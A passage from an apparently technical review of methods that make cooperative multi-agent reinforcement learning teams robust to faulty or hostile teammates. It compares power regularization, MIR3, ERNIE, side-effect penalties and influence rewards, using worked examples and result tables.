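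These results show that both methods optimize the objective, but lower total power doesn't necessarily make the team better off under attack. For agent 0, a hostile action at a random step would lower the ordinary team's reward by about $217.1/105 \approx 2.1$ and the PRIM team's by about 0.8. The ordinary team would still have the higher reward, about 102.8 compared with 93.6. If losses add up, PRIM would have the higher reward only with more than eight hostile actions per episode. An attacker would choose the most damaging step instead of a random one, and the totals don't show how large the loss at that step would be.

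### When one mistake causes an explosion

The case for power regularization is much stronger in the second kitchen, called Explosion. The ingredients are now chemicals, and mixing the wrong ones reduces the reward by 100,000. Li and Dennis lowered $\lambda$ to 0.0001. The last SBPR row replaces the learned adversary with one that always uses whatever is in front of it, and averages three runs instead of five.

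| Training | Task reward | Power over agent 0 | Power over agent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 104.7 | 139,950 | 242,364 |
| SBPR | 105.0 | 297,351 | 78,370 |
| SBPR, fixed adversary | 65.5 | 174 | 218 |
| PRIM | 94.2 | 138 | 132 |

Only PRIM avoided catastrophic power while keeping most of the reward. The fixed adversary also reduced power, but the team lost more than a third of its reward. The large values for ordinary training vary widely between runs, partly because either cook may end up at the shared pot.

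SBPR struggles here because it has to learn from very rare events. A hostile action occurs in about one episode in 96, usually at a step where it does no harm. At a dangerous step, the agent loses nothing 9,999 times out of 10,000 and loses 100,000 the other time. The average loss is 10, but the standard deviation is about 1,000, so the agent would need roughly a million visits to estimate the average to within 10%. PRIM instead calculates what the hostile action would have done and penalizes the agent by $0.0001 \times 100{,}000 = 10$ on every visit.

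SBPR did better than Li and Dennis expected, though only after a lot of tuning. In some settings the cooks ignored the danger, and in others they settled on an assembly line that avoided explosions but made fewer soups. SBPR relied on the adversary being weak early in training, so the cooks could learn to make soup before the explosions began. Mguni and colleagues address a related problem with MARTA's Switcher, which they train to choose when faults happen.

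When an explosion is at stake, the extra safety is worth the lower return in episodes without attacks, even if attacks are rare. If an episode contains at most one hostile action, at a random step, PRIM has a higher average return than ordinary training once more than about one episode in 130 contains a hostile action for agent 0, or one in 220 for agent 1. These figures are rough because the results of ordinary training varied so much.

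### Two harmless actions that are ruinous together

Real faults often last longer than one step, a danger that a definition based on one hostile action can miss completely.

Suppose a robot must carry a load along either a shared route, which earns it 10, or a private route, which earns it 8. On the shared route, two clamps hold the load above the robot, and either clamp can hold it alone. The robot's partner controls the clamps and can open one at each of two steps. Once the robot has started along the shared route, it can't leave.

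| Clamps the partner opens | Shared route | Private route |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 |
| 1 | 10 | 8 |
| 2 | −1,000 | 8 |

At the start, one hostile action would not lower the robot's reward, so the partner's power is zero. It is also zero at every later step of normal play, because both clamps are closed and opening one is harmless. The penalized score of the shared route is therefore 10 for every $\lambda$, and the robot takes that route. If the partner is then hostile for two steps in a row, it drops the load.

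Applying the penalty in every state doesn't help, because the robot has no choice left once one clamp is open. The partner's power in that state is $10 - (-1{,}000) = 1{,}010$, so the penalty would give the robot a reason to step aside if it could.

Power can still limit the damage from a long attack if the designer adds it up over the right states. Let $\tilde{\pi}$ be the joint policy when $j$ is hostile throughout and the others behave as usual. With $\gamma = 1$,

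$$U_i^{\text{task}}(\pi \mid s) - U_i^{\text{task}}(\tilde{\pi} \mid s) \le \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{\pi}}\Big[\sum_t \text{power}(i,j \mid s_t, \pi)\Big]$$

Each hostile action lowers the agent's expected return by at most $j$'s power in the current state, so the total expected loss is at most the expected sum of $j$'s power over the states the attack reaches. The training objective only counts power in states that normal play reaches. On the shared route, $j$'s power sums to $0 + 1{,}010$ during the attack, which equals the agent's loss, but to zero in normal play. A guarantee therefore requires $j$'s power to be low in every state an adversary could bring about.

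The two algorithms, as printed, account for disasters that take several hostile actions slightly better than the definition does. SBPR allows hostile actions to follow one another, so the expected loss on the shared route is $1{,}010\lambda^2$. PRIM gives the same figure because its value estimates include the penalties for later power. Both would choose the private route if $\lambda$ were above about 0.045. But a disaster that takes $k$ hostile actions has weight $\lambda^k$, which soon becomes negligible as $k$ grows. At the setting used for Explosion, even two-action disasters would have almost no influence on training.

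Li and Dennis leave deviations over several steps to future work. They also did not train an adversary over whole episodes against a finished team, the way Wang and colleagues trained one against KataGo. Their evidence for robustness comes from two similar gridworlds with two cooks, and it is mostly a drop in the quantity the agents were trained to reduce. No test included a teammate that broke down permanently or acquired new incentives, although these are two of the three problems the method is meant to address.

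### Extending the penalty to messages

Piazza, Karimi and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Coordination under Misaligned Communication via Power Regularization*, applied the idea to agents that communicate. They measure a co-player's power by how much reward an agent loses when that co-player takes one hostile action and also sends a false message. With several co-players, they penalize the largest individual power, which avoids the weakness of averaging power across them.

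One of the three tests includes trained adversaries that act for a whole episode. In it, six agents moved around a grid. The cooperative agents earned a point for each new cell they covered, while the adversaries sent misleading messages. The scores are averages over 100 trials.

| Adversaries | Cooperative agents | Score without the penalty | Score with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 218.8 | 257.7 |
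| 2 | 4 | 93.6 | 204.9 |
| 3 | 3 | 33.5 | 188.9 |

The benefit grew with the number of adversaries and carried over to larger teams without retraining. In a group of 18 adversaries and 18 cooperative agents, the penalty raised the score from 61.9 to 232.7. A team of five scored lower when the researchers switched its messages off, so the agents had not learned to ignore each other.

This is better evidence of robustness than a drop in measured power, but its cause is uncertain. Only the regularized agents received false messages in training, and that exposure may explain much of the difference. Piazza and colleagues report no results in this task for agents trained on the same attacks without the penalty.

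The drawback is clearest in the paper's game with two doors. A team earns 1 if it opens them in two steps, but only 0.5 if it waits until the third. Ordinary agents rely on a message to act quickly, and their reward fell from 1 to 0.368 when the message was false. With $\lambda = 0.75$, the agent learned a slower policy that hardly depended on the message. It earned 0.497 under attack, but only 0.464 in training. By these figures, the slower policy has the higher average reward only if messages are false in more than about 80% of games. The abstract's claim that cooperative performance is preserved fits the pursuit game better, since the regularized team kept a 100% success rate there.

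### Adversaries that adapt, cooperate or have their own goals

*Learning to Contest* (2026) suggests that a stronger test of power regularization would need co-players trained to exploit the team. The study trained six agents to cooperate fairly despite free-riders, then tested them against new free-riders trained to exploit them. It scored each free-rider's advantage as a ratio that approaches 1 when there is little to gain. Agents trained against free-riders that kept learning held the ratio to about 1.2 to 1.5, compared with 1.8 to 2.2 for agents trained against a fixed kind. Free-riders want a larger share, not the team's failure, but the result is still a reason to doubt that training against one-step hostile actions alone prepares a team for a co-player that adapts.

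Attackers can also work together. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attack that disrupts one agent and then the teammates that come to its aid, and reports that existing robust training methods were highly susceptible to it. The measure Li and Dennis use covers only one co-player at a time. If two partners each controlled one of the clamps, neither alone would have any power over the robot, but together they could drop the load in a single step.

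A worst-case measure may also be too pessimistic about co-players that have goals of their own. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, a later project that includes Dennis, point out that an adversary in a cooperative game can simply sabotage the task, which teaches its partner nothing. In their example, the agent chooses between two actions, $A$ and $B$, and its partner has an action $E$ that gives the agent −1 whatever it does. If the agent normally earns $r$, the partner's power is $r + 1$, and the penalized score is

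$$r - \lambda(r + 1) = (1-\lambda)r - \lambda$$

For any $\lambda$ below 1, the penalty leaves the ranking of the agent's actions unchanged, so it can't make the agent safer from $E$ or give it any incentive to prepare for a partner that merely coordinates differently.

Lauffer and colleagues restrict the adversary to policies that would be the best response to some possible partner, which rules out $E$. To train such an adversary, they let it maximize its own reward alongside a second agent, the "manipulator", which steers what the adversary learns. In the example, the agent then learns to choose $A$ and $B$ with equal probability. This guarantees it an average of at least 0.5 against any partner that plays sensibly, but does not protect it against one that plays $E$.

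## Do other limits on influence help, and what do they cost?

Power regularization makes a healthy agent less vulnerable to its teammates. "Constraining influence" can also mean training an agent to have smaller effects of its own, or restricting from outside what it can do. The difference matters most once an attacker has taken over the agent.

Suppose a warehouse robot often passes a tall, loaded shelf. Its partner could learn to stay away from the shelf while the robot goes by. The robot could learn from a penalty for knocking things over, or the owner could fit a device that limits the robot's speed near shelves. If an attacker replaces the robot's software, the robot loses what the penalty taught it. The partner still keeps its distance, and the speed limiter still works unless the attacker can disable it. An attack on the robot's camera is an intermediate case, because the trained policy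 still chooses the actions, but a false image can make a harmful action look harmless.

Limiting a co-player from outside means reducing its possible actions from a set $A$ to a smaller set $C$. If all later behaviour stays the same, the worst it can do to agent $i$ with one action can't get worse:

$$\min_{a \in C} Q_i(s,a) \ge \min_{a \in A} Q_i(s,a)$$

The restriction also applies when nobody is attacking, so it may reduce reward. In the kitchen that Li and Dennis used, closing the shared pot to both cooks would stop either from spoiling a soup in it, but the team could then make eight soups instead of nine. Closing it to one cook would still allow nine, as long as the barrier didn't lengthen that cook's route. Li and Dennis tested only learned limits, not barriers.

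### Penalizing an agent's reactions

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) introduces MIR3, which penalizes the mutual information $I(h; a)$ between an agent's history $h$, which is everything it has observed and done so far, and its next action $a$. Mutual information here is the amount by which knowing the history reduces the uncertainty, or entropy, of the action. If a robot takes two actions equally often and its history fully determines which one, the mutual information is 1 bit. If its history has no effect on how it acts, the mutual information is zero. A teammate's past behaviour can affect an agent's action only through the agent's history, so a low value also means that teammates have little effect on the agent's actions in normal play.

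During training, a network estimates an upper limit on each agent's mutual information, and the program subtracts the total from the team's reward:

$$r'_t = r_t - \lambda \sum_i \hat{I}(h^i_t; a^i_t)$$

No adversary takes part in training. Methods that train against adversaries have to consider many cases, since a team of ten has 1,023 possible combinations of hostile members.

The paper also gives a lower bound on robustness. Let $J(\pi)$ be the team's return without an attack plus its worst-case return averaged over all combinations of hostile members, with a bonus for varied actions in both parts. The claim is that

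$$J(\pi) \ge \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \big(r_t - \lambda I(h_t; a_t)\big)\Big]$$

where the expectation is over normal play. The proof assumes that all histories are equally likely when averaged over the possible attacks. The researchers accept that this may be false in some environments and that the bound can be loose. The proof also assumes a particular kind of adversary, one that favours an action more the less likely the original policy was to choose it.

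The printed derivation also drops the reward the team earns under attack, which is valid only if that reward can't be negative or if one subtracts a constant. It combines an entropy from attacked games with one from normal games as if both came from the same games. The right-hand side of the bound therefore doesn't include how much reward the team would lose under attack. The bound is a reason to try the penalty, but it doesn't guarantee any useful level of performance.

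### Reacting to a partner and relying on one

An agent can depend heavily on a partner without reacting to it. In the earlier example, lifting the heavy load together earns 10 and lifting a light load earns 2. Suppose the partner is at the heavy load half the time. The table gives the average reward per load for three rules the robot could follow.

| Rule | Mutual information | Normal reward | Partner never comes | Hostile partner comes but doesn't lift |
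|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift only if the partner is there | 1 bit | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Always try to lift | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Always fetch light loads | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The last two rules carry the same penalty, and always trying to lift earns more in normal conditions, so a strong enough penalty would make the robot do that. But this rule does worst when the partner breaks down. A strong penalty on power would instead favour light loads, because a partner that refuses to lift can't affect them.

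MIR3 may still produce good rules in practice, since a moderate penalty leaves the robot free to use its history where that helps. But experiments have to show whether it improves fault tolerance.

### Tests of MIR3

The experiments are much stronger evidence than the proof. The researchers trained teams for six StarCraft II tasks, adding MIR3 to the standard methods MADDPG and QMIX. They then froze each team and trained a worst-case adversary to control one member, repeating this for every member. A single hostile unit made the original battles impossible to win, so the researchers gave each team extra units.

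MIR3 withstood these attacks better than the four other defences tested, M3DDPG, ROMAX, ROM-Q and ERNIE. It also did better in battles with two hostile units, and it performed about as well as ordinary training when there was no attack. The other defences, which all prepared agents for some form of attack, worked well against the adversaries used in training but failed against the stronger ones trained afterwards.

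In a battle of four units against three enemies, one of the four was hostile. An ordinary MADDPG team followed the hostile unit forward without shooting and died. Teams with defenses other than MIR3 were rarely drawn off course, but they no longer concentrated their fire. MIR3's units stayed on course and concentrated their fire, but in a larger battle of nine against eight, even they sometimes failed to coordinate.

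MIR3 also requires little extra computation. It lengthened training by 3% to 17%, depending on the task and the method it was added to, while the other defences lengthened it by 42% to 362%.

The researchers then tested MIR3 on the same robot-gathering task as AMI, again moving policies trained in simulation, including the adversary's, to ten real robots. MIR3's average reward was 14.29% higher than the best alternative's. The MIR3 robots stayed together, while several robots in the ordinary team failed to gather and the adversary led one or more robots astray in the other defended teams.

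In simulation, an ordinary team of robots gathered and then waited indefinitely for the hostile robot, while the MIR3 team chased it, although the MIR3 team had never met a hostile robot in training. Because the MIR3 team reacted to the hostile robot, its higher reward didn't come simply from ignoring other robots. The real robots did not chase the hostile robot. The evidence for MIR3 is better than the evidence for power regularization in one important respect, because MIR3's adversaries trained against the finished teams and acted for whole episodes.

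### Limiting sudden changes

In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (2023), Bukharin, Li and colleagues limit how sharply an agent's behaviour can change. Their method, ERNIE, penalises each agent in a team according to how much a small perturbation of its observation can alter its policy's output. The penalty is much like the one Zhang and colleagues used for single agents in 2020. ERNIE also accounts for how the perturbation will change when the policy does, which makes training more stable.

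Suppose a change of size $x$ to the observation changes the agent's action probabilities by at most $L_\pi x$ in total. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, any series of changes within the budget $\epsilon$ can alter the agent's value by at most

$$\frac{2 L_\pi \epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The bound has the same drawback as the earlier one for single agents. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it limits the loss usefully only if $L_\pi\epsilon$ is below 0.01.

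Smoothness can also reduce reward. Bukharin and colleagues proved that a smooth policy close to the best one exists if rewards and transitions change gradually with the state. But the closer the policy must come to the best return, the more sharply it may need to change, and in their result halving the permitted loss doubles the limit on sharpness. The assumption of gradual change fails at the edge of a loading dock, where a few centimetres can separate a safe move from a fall. Bukharin and colleagues expect smoothness to remain useful where such places are rare.

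A second version, ERNIE-A, deals with teammates that change their actions. It penalizes the largest change in the team's estimated value that altering the actions of at most $K$ agents can cause:

$$\max_{a' \,:\, \text{at most } K \text{ agents differ from } a} \big(Q(s,a) - Q(s,a')\big)^2$$

With $K = 1$, this resembles a penalty on 1-step adversarial power, although it also counts changes that would help the team. But the penalty acts on the network that estimates value, so it may change the estimate without changing the danger. Suppose two robots earn 10 if both lift and nothing if one stops. A network that minimizes its squared errors on those two values, plus half the squared difference between its estimates, will estimate 7.5 and 2.5. It then estimates the loss from a stopped robot as 5, when the real loss is still 10. The penalty helps only if the altered estimates lead the agents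 to a safer policy.

In a traffic simulation, Bukharin and colleagues used four agents to control the lights on a two-by-two grid of junctions. ERNIE-A kept a higher reward than the other methods when the researchers adversarially changed a randomly chosen agent's action 3% or 5% of the time, which is far milder than a takeover. The observation version of ERNIE also held up better when the researchers changed the cars' speed, the traffic flow or the road layout. Training on random noise helped against random noise but did poorly when the cars' speed changed. Across ten training runs, the best results were the same with and without ERNIE, and the benefit came from fewer very bad runs.

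### Regularization as an imaginary adversary

A penalty can give some protection against an adversary even if no adversary takes part in training. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, analyse penalties that keep a policy $\pi$ close to a reference policy $\pi_0$. They show that the penalized return equals the worst return the policy could earn if an adversary altered the rewards within a certain set:

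$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \Big(r - \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\Big)\Big] = \min_{\Delta r} \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t (r - \Delta r)\Big]$$

A smaller $\beta$ means a stronger penalty. In every state, the adversary's changes $\Delta r$ have to satisfy

$$\sum_a \pi_0(a \mid s)\, e^{\beta \Delta r(a,s)} \le 1$$

For example, suppose there are two actions, the reference policy picks each half the time, and the agent picks the first 80% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the adversary's best choice is to lower the first action's reward by 0.47 and raise the second's by 0.92. These changes lower the agent's average reward by 0.19, which equals the penalty.

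MIR3 fits this description, because mutual information is the average distance between an agent's policy for each history and its overall mix of actions. Using that mix as the reference policy gives MIR3 a guarantee that doesn't need the assumption about histories. But the guarantee covers only altered rewards, and the condition above excludes many natural attacks because it implies that the average reward under the reference policy can't fall. In the Attack-Defense game, an opponent that plays $Z$ cuts the reward for $X$ from 3 to 0 and leaves the reward for $Y$ at 2. If the reference policy ever plays $X$, the guarantee doesn't cover this attack for any value of $\beta$.

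In a longer task, a hostile teammate also changes which states come next. Brekelmans and colleagues cite Esther Derman and colleagues (2021), who handle changes in the environment's dynamics with a separate penalty on the value function. The equivalence therefore doesn't show that regularized agents can withstand a captured teammate.

### Limiting an agent's own effects

Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed a penalty on side effects in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020). They give the agent several auxiliary goals in addition to its real one. Apart from a scaling factor, its reward becomes

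$$R(s,a) - \lambda \sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

where $Q_i$ measures how well the agent could pursue auxiliary goal $i$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. A robot that wedges a shelf across an aisle makes many goals harder to reach, so it pays a penalty. It also pays if it takes control of every charging station, because that makes many goals easier. The method therefore discourages both damage and the accumulation of power.

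Turner and colleagues tested the penalty in small grid worlds and later in SafeLife, a more complex game in which agents can disturb growing patterns. These tests measured side effects. They didn't include an attacker who takes over the agent, or measure how well teammates cope with such a takeover, so they provide no direct evidence of robustness to attack.

A captured agent would no longer obey the penalty, but its earlier restraint could still help. If the robot never took control of the charging stations, an attacker who seizes it doesn't automatically get them, at least until the attacker has had time to take them.

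### Rewarding influence instead

Some researchers do the opposite and reward agents for influencing each other. Natasha Jaques and colleagues (2019), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compare what agent $j$ is likely to do after agent $k$'s actual action with what it would do on average over $k$'s possible actions:

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(a^j \mid a^k, s^j) \,\big\|\, p(a^j \mid s^j)\big)$$

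The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero if the two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they become more different. On average, this reward equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions, so it encourages much the same kind of connection that MIR3 penalizes.

The reward improved coordination and the group's total reward in games where agents share resources. One agent learned to move only when it was going after apples, so another agent that saw it moving could infer that there were apples out of view. A broken or hostile agent could mislead others by moving when it wasn't going after apples, but the experiments didn't test this.

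Fayad and Ibrahim (2021), in *Influence-Based Reinforcement Learning for Intrinsically-Motivated Agents*, reward a narrower kind of influence, which brings teammates' results closer to their targets. In one task, two agents had to push a heavy box in the same direction at the same time to move it. Their method scored 146.66, compared with 86.67 for the reward of Jaques and colleagues, though results varied widely between runs. In another task, two agents had to open doors for each other to reach a room. Their method succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 25% for the reward of Jaques and colleagues. The method also rewards exploration, so influence may explain only part of the improvement. Agents that couldn't respond to each other would find it very hard to learn either task.

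Depending on a teammate therefore provides useful information but also creates risk. In the heavy-load example, a robot that checks whether its partner is there earns 6 per load, while one that ignores its partner earns at most 5. The information is worth 1 per load in normal conditions, but a hostile partner can exploit the robot's reliance on it by turning up and refusing to lift.

### How strong should the limit be?

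In one StarCraft II battle, the MIR3 researchers tried penalty weights $\lambda$ from 0.00001 to 0.1. Up to 0.0005, the penalty made the team more robust and slightly improved its results without an attack. Higher values made performance collapse with or without an attack, because the agents could no longer use their histories. The best value depends on the task, and the researchers used 0.00005 for the robots. Although MIR3 needs no adversary during training, they chose $\lambda$ based partly on results under attack.

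A team could instead keep using information from teammates and practise coping without it. In *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly divide a team into two groups and use mutual information to work out how the second group influences the first. One attack zeroes the parts of the first group's observations that reveal most about the second. Another changes actions to break the link between the groups. In a StarCraft II example with one unit in the first group and seven in the second, the parts selected for hiding were the ones that show the other seven units.

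Lee and colleagues train the team under these attacks, using many different divisions of its agents. They report that the team did better than earlier robust methods against a range of attacks, and also when some agents were missing. Like the assembly line that splits up after a failure, the agents can still cooperate when everyone is working. But hiding a teammate mainly simulates a loss of contact, not a hostile teammate that stays in view and gives misleading signals. The attack on actions may cover that case only partly, because it is designed to break coordination rather than to find the most harmful behaviour.

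Ordinary training settings also affect comparisons between such methods. Li, Mao and colleagues found that better settings alone raised robustness by an average of 34.78% for standard methods and 65.83% for methods designed to be robust. In 9 of the 18 tasks they studied, the settings affected results more than the choice of learning algorithm did. Stopping training early and using a higher learning rate for the value network helped, while giving all agents the same network weights, a common practice, could hurt. These percentages can't be compared directly with MIR3's 14.29% advantage on the robots, because the tasks were different. The MIR3 tests used the same settings for every method, which is fairer than tuning only one, but those settings may still have suited some methods better than others.
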